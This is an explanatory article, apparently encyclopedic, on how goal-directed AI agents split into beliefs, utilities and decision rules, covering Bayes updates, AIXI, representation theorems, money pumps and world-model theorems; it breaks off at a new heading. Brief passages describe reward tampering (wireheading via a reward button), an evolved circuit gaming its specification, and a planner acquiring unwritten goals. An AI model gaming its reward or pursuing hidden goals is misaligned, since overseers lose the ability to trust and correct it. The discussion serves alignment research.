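# Beliefs, utility and decision theory in a goal-directed AI agent, and where the split fails when the agent is part of its own world

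## What are the parts of a goal-directed agent?

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions based on the outcomes it expects from them. The term covers chess programs, warehouse robots, the firms in economics textbooks and, on some accounts, people. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists commonly describe such an agent as having three parts. Its beliefs describe how the world is and how it responds to action. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Its decision rule uses the beliefs and the utility function to choose an action. The formal theory grew out of work that Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage published between 1931 and 1954, and researchers still use much of its vocabulary to describe artificial agents.

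In artificial intelligence, an agent's beliefs are usually called its world model, which is most often a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. The agent's epistemology is the machinery that builds this model and revises it as evidence comes in. To choose between options, the agent needs a decision theory and a planner. The decision theory specifies which quantity the agent should maximise, and the planner searches the options and returns the one with the highest score. Writers often treat these two as the same thing, which does no harm in easy cases.

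### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a campus. It can cut through a courtyard or go round by the road. The courtyard is either dry or icy, the robot cannot see which, and on ice it falls over. Its designers have chosen these utilities:

| | Courtyard is dry | Courtyard is icy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the courtyard | 10 | −10 |
| Take the road | 5 | 5 |

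The robot's world model gives ice a probability of 0.2. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome under the action, and add up the results:

- Courtyard: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6
- Road: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5

So the robot takes the courtyard, and accepts a fall on one morning in five.

Now put a cheap frost light at the courtyard gate. It comes on in 80% of icy mornings and, because it is cheap, in 20% of dry ones as well. This morning it is on. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of ice:

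$$P(\text{icy}\mid\text{lit})=\frac{P(\text{lit}\mid\text{icy})\,P(\text{icy})}{P(\text{lit})}=\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8}=\frac{0.16}{0.32}=0.5$$

The 0.2 is the prior probability of ice, and the 0.5 is the posterior. The courtyard now has an expected utility of 0 and the road still has 5, so the robot takes the road. Its goals and its rule for choosing have not changed.

If the probability of ice is *p*, the courtyard is worth 10 − 20*p*, which beats the road's 5 whenever *p* is below 0.25. The utilities set that threshold, and the robot's beliefs determine whether *p* is below it, so a designer can change either without changing the other.

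Changing only the utilities can change what the robot does. If the parcel holds blood for a transfusion, arriving late by the road is worth −5. The light is on and the probability of ice is still 0.5, but the robot now takes the courtyard, which is worth 0. Changing only the beliefs can have the same effect. With the original utilities, but in a milder town where ice forms on one morning in twenty, the same light raises the probability of ice from 0.05 to only 0.04/0.23, or about 0.17. The courtyard is then worth roughly 6.5, and the robot takes it.

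These are choices on a single morning. A policy covers every morning at once: it maps everything the agent might observe to what the agent does. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) writes it as a function from histories, meaning past actions and what followed them, to the next action. One light and two routes make four possible policies, and the robot can rate all of them before it reaches the gate, using the original numbers:

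| If the light is on | If the light is off | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | Courtyard | 6 |
| Road | Road | 5 |
| Road | Courtyard | 7.6 |
| Courtyard | Road | 3.4 |

A robot that updates by Bayes' rule each morning and then picks the better act will follow the policy worth 7.6 without drawing up the table. Rating policies in advance leads to the same choices here as rating acts after the observation, because neither the ice nor the light depends on which policy the robot has. The best policy that ignores the light is worth 6, so using the light adds 1.6.

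### Reward is not quite utility

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, usually replaces the table of outcomes with a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and treats this as one instance of maximising expected utility. Most versions also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less, and use the discounted sum as the utility function. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen, which favours the agent that finishes sooner.

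Reward still differs from utility, because reward is something the agent receives, while utility is a function of how things turn out. Suppose the person who gets the parcel presses a button that sends the robot a reward of 1. If a passer-by presses the button instead, the robot gets its full reward even though the parcel hasn't been delivered. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about utility. The agent has one set of beliefs about states and rewards and another about which utility function is the true one, and it uses each reward it observes to update the second. A chess agent of this kind might start out not knowing which board positions are good and infer this from the rewards.

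### What the planner searches for

A planner choosing between two actions can try both. Chess has too many lines of play to try them all, so practical planners prune and sample. Monte Carlo tree search, a common method, simulates many possible futures and concentrates mostly on the branches that look promising. Improving the planner gets the agent closer to the best option without changing what counts as best.

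Decision theory specifies how the agent uses its beliefs and utility function to choose an action. The obvious procedure is to go through the available actions, work out what would happen under each, and return the one with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that this doesn't specify how to identify the available actions or what "would happen" means. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so someone has to specify how to construct the hypothetical outcomes of the others.

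Yudkowsky and Soares make the gap visible in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) by giving it a symbol of its own. With *x* for what the agent has observed, *o*ⱼ for the possible outcomes and *u* for the utility function, the expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a)=\sum_j P(a\hookrightarrow o_j;\,x)\;u(o_j)$$

The hooked arrow means "if the agent were to do *a*, outcome *o*ⱼ would follow". On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent uses its world model to construct a hypothetical for each action, which describes how things would look if it took that action. It scores each hypothetical with the utility function and takes the action with the highest score. Rival decision theories share this procedure and the utility function, and differ only in what they require the world model to contain and how they derive the hypotheticals from it. Representation theorems, which derive probabilities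 and utilities from conditions on an agent's preferences, don't settle how to derive the hypotheticals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the philosopher James Joyce's version leaves the reading of the arrow as a free parameter.

In their example, an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Evidential decision theory evaluates taking the $1 bill by what one should expect on learning that she took it. She probably had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000, and on that supposition the small bill looks attractive. A defender of the theory can reply that an agent who sees an empty street already knows there is no buyer, so this conclusion does not follow for her. Causal decision theory holds her surroundings fixed and changes only the act, which leaves her $99 worse off. Functional decision theory also rejects the evidential method, but it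 changes the output of the agent's decision function everywhere that function runs. The same planner with the same beliefs and utilities may therefore choose different actions depending on which hypotheticals it scores, and more computing power does not resolve the difference.

This difficulty doesn't arise for the robot. The courtyard is equally likely to be icy whichever way the robot turns, so every reading of the arrow gives the same numbers.

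### AIXI, with every part filled in

The robot's designers handed it two states, a prior and a table of utilities. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what an agent should do when it starts with almost nothing, and in 2000 he answered with a model called AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent outputs an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, until the last cycle, *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

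$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum contains the agent's beliefs. *U* (not utility) is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program *q* is a complete hypothesis about the environment that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. A program's prior weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program three bits shorter than another starts with eight times the weight. This preference for short programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

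The condition under the sum updates the agent's beliefs by keeping only the programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far. Each program is deterministic, so it either reproduces the history or doesn't. As Murphy notes, the likelihood is then 1 or 0, so Bayes' rule simply eliminates the programs that don't match. The robot divided by 0.32, but the formula skips the corresponding division by the total weight of the remaining programs, because dividing every option by the same number doesn't change which is largest. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because Hutter counts them as mixtures of deterministic ones.

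The sum of rewards in square brackets, from now until the end, takes the place of the utility function. The alternating maximisations and sums to its left represent the agent's planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the agent's best reply. When a max is inside a sum, a later action can depend on what the agent has learned by then. In the robot's case, choosing the best route for each light reading gives an average of 7.6, while choosing one route before the reading gives 6. The same structure leads AIXI to explore without an extra term for curiosity because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, actions that reduce uncertainty tend to raise the reward the agent can expect later.

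The decision theory is easy to miss. The actions in *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) are inputs to the program, so "what would happen if the agent did this" can only mean what the program outputs when run on that input.

No computer can carry out the calculation. Some programs run forever without printing what the agent needs to check, and no general method can identify all of them. Hutter calls AIXI's actions limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can keep improving its guess and eventually settle on the right one, but can never confirm that it has settled. The search is a second obstacle, though only because of the amount of computation it takes. With two actions and two possible responses per cycle, twenty cycles make 4²⁰ branches, or about 1.1 trillion.

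Researchers have therefore replaced the pieces one at a time. A program called MC-AIXI-CTW uses a data-compression method in place of the sum over all programs and a sampling search in place of the full alternation. By Hutter's account, a single such agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker without being given the rules. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) changes the bracket instead, extending AIXI from summed reward to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because AI alignment may call for a "modular and user-specifiable utility function".

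Nobody can build AIXI, but it can serve as an ideal for practical agents to approximate. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter compares it to minimax, the exact search that game-playing programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about chess. No machine can search the full game tree, but it would be hard to justify trusting a chess heuristic without first understanding trees and backtracking. AIXI is the ideal partly by definition, since the usual measure of universal intelligence is the average that AIXI maximises. Hutter also reports that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, a result that does not depend on that average. Murphy notes a more practical problem, which is that the theory takes no account of computational limits. The equation therefore doesn't specify how an agent with a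 fixed amount of computation should use it.

The equation, like the robot's table, also assumes that the agent acts from outside the thing it is modelling. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. A real delivery robot is in Emmy's position. Its computer sits in the same courtyard as the ice, the campus scheduler may have simulated its code last night to forecast its route, and a second robot running the same software may be coming the other way. What happens to beliefs, utilities and the rule for choosing when the agent is part of the world it models?

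## Why split an agent into beliefs, goals and a decision rule?

The delivery robot has separate beliefs, utilities and a decision rule because its designers built it that way. People and firms weren't designed like this, so describing them in the same terms needs an argument. The oldest argument starts from preferences and uses the representation theorems, which derive utilities from a consistent ranking of options. Some of the main theorems also derive probabilities from the ranking, while others take them as given. They also differ in what the agent has to rank.

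### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

In 1926 Frank Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He distrusted introspection because people often feel nothing about what they believe most firmly, so he looked at their choices instead. But a choice depends on both belief and desire. Someone who turns down a bet on rain may think rain is unlikely, or may not want the prize. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs how Ramsey separated the two.

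The method needs a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the agent in itself, such as whether a dust storm is blowing on Mars. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow and is offered two deals. One gives it sun if there is a storm and snow if there isn't, and the other does the reverse. If the agent is indifferent between the deals, it must give the storm a probability of one half, because otherwise it would prefer the deal that made sun more likely. The storm can then serve as a fair coin. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome and a coin toss between two others, the value of that outcome is midway between theirs. Repeating this step divides the scale of values as finely as needed.

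Once the scale exists, the agent's other beliefs follow. If the agent is indifferent between *Z* for certain and a deal that pays *X* if *P* is true and *Y* otherwise, then

$$bel(P)=\frac{des(Z)-des(Y)}{des(X)-des(Y)}$$

where *bel* is strength of belief and *des* is desirability. Suppose an observer has worked out that the robot values a quick crossing at 10, a fall at −10 and the road at 5, and one morning finds it indifferent between the two routes. Its probability that the courtyard is dry must be (5 + 10)/(10 + 10), or 0.75. This is the robot's 0.25 threshold for ice, worked out in the opposite direction.

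Ramsey therefore derives both probabilities and utilities. He assumes that the agent can rank conditional deals of this sort, and that the ranking obeys axioms under which differences in value add up as lengths do. His formula also depends on the assumption that the agent chooses by expected desirability. Ramsey regarded this theory of choice as a useful approximation and offered little defence of it. As Bradley argues, he aimed to show how to measure belief if the theory holds, not to show that it does.

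### Lotteries with known odds

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took a shorter route in 1944. Their agent ranks lotteries that come with stated probabilities, so only the utilities remain to derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four axioms that the ranking must satisfy:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*.
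- Continuity: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some lottery over *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third prize.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks options the same way the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would swap a holiday in Bangkok for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam only if the chance of Cardiff were at least 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

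People often violate independence. In a case due to the economist Maurice Allais, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, and lottery 3 to lottery 4. The last column cancels because the two lotteries in each pair pay the same there. The first preference then requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.01*u*($0) + 0.33*u*($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function can satisfy both. One response is to call these people irrational. Another is to treat winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 as a worse outcome than merely winning nothing. The two outcomes can then have different utilities,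 which makes the preferences consistent.

### Savage and Jeffrey

Weather does not come with stated odds, and in 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to do without them. His framework has states, which the agent can't control and is unsure about, and outcomes, which it cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes: it specifies what the agent gets in each state. If the agent's ranking of acts satisfies six axioms, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u* unique up to zero and unit, such that the agent ranks each act *f* by

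$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\,P(s_i)$$

The probabilities come from the agent's preferences between bets. If it would rather win a prize on a dry morning than on an icy one, it must think dry mornings more likely. One axiom ensures that this preference doesn't depend on the prize. Another ensures that the agent can divide states as finely as necessary, for instance by the results of a long series of coin tosses, which turns the comparisons into numerical probabilities.

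Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform. The robot's problem has two states and three outcomes (a quick delivery, a slow one and a fall), which makes 3² = 9 acts, but the robot can perform only two of them. In one of the other seven, it falls when the courtyard is dry and crosses quickly when there is ice. Describing the outcomes more fully makes this worse, because if "a fall on ice" is an outcome, some act must produce it in the dry courtyard. But Savage needs full descriptions, because his axioms require that an outcome's value not depend on the state in which it occurs. The axioms are also plausible only if the states are independent of the acts.

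Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, has no separate category of acts. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent can believe or desire any of them. The desirability of a proposition *p* is an average over the ways *p*ᵢ in which it could be true:

$$Des(p)=\sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p)$$

If *p* is "the robot takes the courtyard", the formula still gives 6. But the probabilities are now conditional on the act, so a smoker can treat her lifespan as uncertain without assuming that it is independent of whether she smokes. She also doesn't have to rank impossible acts.

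Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem for Jeffrey's theory. It requires the agent's ranking of propositions to be complete, transitive and continuous. When *p* and *q* are incompatible, "*p* or *q*" must also never rank above both or below both. A further axiom, Impartiality, makes it possible to tell from the ranking when two propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". The theorem derives both probabilities and desirabilities from the ranking, but it determines them less precisely than Savage's theorem does. The same ranking can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

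Jeffrey's agent also assigns a probability to each of its own acts, including the one it is deciding on. Isaac Levi thought that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, also defends them, and argues that they cause trouble for attempts to use Savage's framework to show that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Jeffrey's picture is more natural for an agent that is part of the world it models, since its acts are events in that world like any others.

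### Acting as if

All these theorems show that a consistent agent acts as if it had probabilities and utilities, but none shows what is inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser of expected utility, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps all his own preferences. Such a theorem would assign Holmes the same probabilities and utilities as before, although these no longer describe what he believes and desires.

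Even the numbers are less certain than Savage's uniqueness result suggests. Compare the original robot with a second one that gives ice a probability of 0.5 and has different utilities:

| | Probability of ice | Courtyard (dry, icy) | Road (dry, icy) | Expected utility (courtyard, road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 0.2 | 10, −10 | 5, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Second robot | 0.5 | 16, −4 | 8, 2 | 6, 5 |

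The second robot's utilities are the original ones multiplied by 1.6 on dry mornings and by 0.4 on icy ones, which exactly offsets the change in the probabilities. For a quick crossing in the dry, for example, 0.8 × 10 and 0.5 × 16 are both 8. Since expected utility is the sum of these products, the robots assign the same value to every act, including Savage's impossible ones. They also make the same choices after seeing new evidence. When the frost light comes on, the second robot's probability of ice rises to 0.8. The courtyard is then worth 0 and the road 3.2, so it takes the road, as the original robot does.

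An observer therefore can't tell whether the robot thinks ice is unlikely, or thinks ice is as likely as not but cares a quarter as much about what happens on icy mornings as on dry ones. Savage gets a unique answer because he considers only utility functions that give an outcome the same value in every state. This excludes the second robot's utility function, which assigns slow delivery by road a value of 8 on a dry morning and 2 on an icy one.

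Further preferences can distinguish the two robots. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second ranking, over lotteries that determine the state as well as the prize. The original robot would be indifferent between a slow delivery on a dry morning and a slow delivery on an icy one, while the second would prefer the dry morning. But a robot can't choose the weather, so its choice of route will never reveal this preference.

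### Money pumps

The usual argument for why an agent should satisfy the axioms is that it will lose money if it doesn't. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of an agent that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. The agent starts with an apple and £1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again, but only 97p. After 33 rounds of these swaps, it has an apple and 1p.

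An agent that sees all three offers coming can avoid the loss. It knows that if it accepts the carrot, it will then pay to get the apple back. It prefers the banana to the apple, so it keeps the banana. Defenders of the argument have designed more elaborate series of trades to exploit farsighted agents. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not against agents that violate continuity.

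Some writers on AI use these money pumps to predict that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. They reason that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and that an agent anyone can pump is not competent. Bales rejects every step of this argument.

The simplest problem is that there is no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would pay the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk, or one a million times smaller. This doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may look foolish. An AI that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might behave this way.

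Bales also doubts that competent agents avoid money pumps. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular, yet firms with such boards survive fierce competition. Such a flaw does no harm unless somebody knows about it and has the right goods to trade. In practice, fraudsters exploit people by lying and employers do it by using their economic power, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Consistency also takes computation that the agent could use elsewhere. An AI with circular preferences might not even want a consistent successor, because the successor would pay for some swaps that the AI considers losses.

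His last and most damaging objection is that any behaviour fits some utility function, even if only one that gives a positive value to doing exactly what the agent does. The fruit trader maximises expected utility if its utilities depend on the time, so that it values a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. Redescribing the outcomes also made the choices in Allais's example consistent with expected utility. If nothing limits how we describe outcomes, we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from knowing that it will maximise expected utility.

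Bales also offers the best reply, which is to claim less. The model can assume continuity for simplicity, without a money-pump argument to support it. Competitive pressure can make AI systems more consistent, though not fully, mostly in situations that they meet often or where people could exploit them. And if we have reason to expect fairly simple utility functions, perhaps from studying how developers train current systems, the prediction has content again. This seems right, but the prediction then depends mostly on the assumption about utility functions, which needs evidence about actual systems that the axioms can't provide. Bales also considers only whether an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility, so even if the argument succeeded completely, it wouldn't show that the AI contains a utility function.

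### Designing the parts separately

A designer can ignore much of this, because the designer decides what goes inside the agent. The robot's designers could change its utilities, even to perverse ones, without touching its planner. If they multiply every number in its table by −1, the robot will use the same planner to choose the courtyard when the frost light is on and the road when it is off. This is the worst of its four policies by the original utilities, and the robot needs its beliefs about ice just as much to find it as it would to find the best one.

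The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises the point by claiming that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which goals a given training method will produce. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is good and then want it. David Lewis tried to rule this out within decision theory. He argued that if an agent's desire for something had to match its belief that the thing is good, the agent would become incoherent as it updated its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies, some of which formulate the link in ways his proof doesn't rule out, so the question remains open. The orthogonality thesis can be true even if Lewis's argument fails, though, because it requires only that capable agents without such a link are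 possible.

Swapping goals is harder when the agent builds its own world model. Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring an agent by how much diamond the world contains after it acts, with diamond defined by an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's model is a program that simulates quantum physics, somebody has to find the atoms in it before the utility function can score anything. They call this the ontology identification problem. An improvement to the agent's beliefs can therefore disable its goals, so the two are less independent than they appear in the robot's table.

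The split also lets designers trace a mistake to one part. Suppose the robot takes the road every morning for a month. The frost light may be stuck on, someone may have typed −100 for a fall, or the search may be stopping after the first option. An engineer can check the probability, the table and the search in turn, and each fault has its own repair. Soares and Fallenstein divide their research programme along similar lines, with separate problems for world models, decision theory and the specification of values. They contrast this kind of understanding with relying on tests, and cite an evolutionary algorithm that had to produce an oscillator and turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit oscillated, but it contained no statement of its goal or assumptions for an engineer to check.

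This advantage depends on access to the agent's beliefs, goals and decision rule. From outside, the two robots with different beliefs about ice look the same, and a similar ambiguity prevents us from inferring both a planner and its reward from behaviour alone.

### Minds that mix the parts, and systems that spread them out

Human minds are poor evidence for the split. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people know cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Many will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, although either trip saves $10. People also give in to temptation while believing it is against their own interests. Fear, habit and impulse seem to affect what people do directly, rather than through their beliefs or considered desires.

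A defender can put all of this into the utility function by counting the thrill of a bargain or a momentary craving as something the person values. Meacham and Weisberg reply that utility then becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial. This is Bales's last objection applied to people. It counts against the split as a description of human psychology, but it doesn't show that an engineer would be wrong to build an agent this way.

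Engineers can also put the parts in different systems. An agent needs goals, some grasp of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, but these don't all have to come from the same source. A map application plans routes to destinations its user chooses. A doctor treating an unconscious patient supplies the knowledge, plans the treatment and carries it out, while the goals are the patient's. An AI developer could similarly keep the goal as a written instruction, have one model report on the situation and another propose plans, and use ordinary software to carry them out. The planner might then need no goals of its own, and engineers could test each component separately.

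The components would still depend on one another. The model that describes the situation needs some information about the goal, because which details matter depends on what the agent is trying to do. Passing all the relevant detail between systems also takes time and computation. Components developed together will probably work better than ones assembled from different sources. It may also be hard to train a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals. If that happened, the planner would contain a second set of goals that its designers never wrote down.

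## Do capable agents contain these parts, and can an observer tell them apart?

A designer can give an agent a world model, a utility function and a planner. Developers of large neural networks mostly train a network until it performs well instead, and its internal structure is whatever the training produced. Researchers don't yet know whether such a network ends up with the three parts anyway. As early as 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world internally.

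Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks more generally whether a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. These would be separate parts with narrow connections between them. The search process takes in a goal, queries the world model and returns a plan, and it exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. The world model takes in observations and answers the queries. Values enter as the goal, which probably has to refer to things in the world model.

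Wentworth does not count showing that a system behaves as if it had these parts. That excludes the representation theorems and the Good Regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which is often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that Conant and Ashby prove something weaker. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on that information, but it need not do this internally. Wentworth's version adds an information bottleneck, which can force the regulator to build a model.

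Commenters on Wentworth's post suggested systems that steer the world without obvious parts such as a world model or a search process. In one, a computer sends out simple robots every day to collect some resource, and bases the next day's robots on the ones that collected the most. The fleet keeps improving, although no robot plans anything and the computer only counts and copies. If the computer also trains a predictor on video from the robots and searches for behaviours that the predictor rates highly, it gains a world model and a search process, but these only speed up a system that already worked. Another commenter described a program that samples possible world models afresh at every step, nudges its plan towards what would work in each, and never stores an overall model. It should arrive at the same plan as a program with separate parts, though with more computation. If anything forces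 the parts to separate, it may be the need for efficiency. A lookup table with the right action for every possible history could match any agent's behaviour without this structure, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the history.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Recent theorems address the narrower question of how much a capable agent's behaviour must reveal about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. In state *s*, action *a* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the current state exactly, can eventually get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities with a limit on its error.

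The agent receives a goal and the history, and returns an action. The simplest goals require some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. A maintenance robot might need either to complete a series of repair steps in order or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

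A bounded goal-conditioned agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth *n*. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its policy π must satisfy

$$P(\text{goal achieved}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{goal achieved}\mid\pi')$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition requires only this competence, so the agent need not plan or have consistent preferences.

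To find out what the agent knows about one transition, an observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in two incompatible ways. Suppose the delivery robot gets across the courtyard with probability 0.8 each time it enters, and otherwise falls. The observer tells it to do one of the following:

- flash its left lamp, then enter the courtyard ten times and get across at most *k* times
- flash its right lamp, then enter the courtyard ten times and get across more than *k* times

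Flashing a lamp only commits the robot to one of the options. If *k* is 7, the first option can succeed with probability 0.32 and the second with probability 0.68, so an optimal robot flashes the right-hand lamp. If *k* is 8, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it flashes the left-hand lamp. The observer raises *k* from 0, finds that the robot switches lamps at 8, and divides by the ten attempts to get 0.8. A robot with δ = 0.5 may settle for an option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 8 or 9, and the estimate would be 0.8 or 0.9. The observer needs to see only the robot's first move for each *k*.

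Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the lamp and two for each attempt. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to limit how far the switching point can be from the average number of successes. For a transition with *P* = 0.5 and an agent with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. The limit is the same for an agent that fails much more often but can handle longer goals, with δ = 0.9 and *n* = 451. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With *P* = 0.01 and the original *n* and δ, the limit is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

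Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random action, with ten agents per amount, and queried them at maximum goal depths from 10 to 600. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with the least training and the shallowest goals, and 0.031 with the most training and depths of 200 or more. Deeper goals barely helped with the least trained agents, whose error never fell below 0.155, presumably because they had little knowledge to recover. The procedure worked even though the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents, since each one failed completely at some goals.

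However, each of these agents learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. Only the theorem supports the claim that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

With the same questions, the procedure can also recover false beliefs if the observer assumes that the agent is competent according to its own world model, rather than in the real environment. This requires much less consistency from the agent than Savage's axioms do, because the agent only has to reveal the action it would take, not rank every act.

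### Agents with narrower goals

The theorem depends on goals that take several steps. If the agent must achieve every goal immediately after its first action, it needs to know only which action is best for each goal. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from such an agent's choices, even if they are optimal. This is because the same choices would also be optimal in any environment where all actions had the same effects.

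Many reinforcement learning agents pursue a single reward rather than whatever goal they are given. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, treat the need for a world model as one component of the agent structure problem, and calculate how much the optimal policy for one reward reveals about the environment. Their observer starts with a uniform prior over all transition probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. By symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal provides exactly 20 × log₂ 5 bits, or about 46. A full description of the environment would require 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore act optimally for its one reward while its policy contains little information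 about how its environment works.

### Random choices and hidden states

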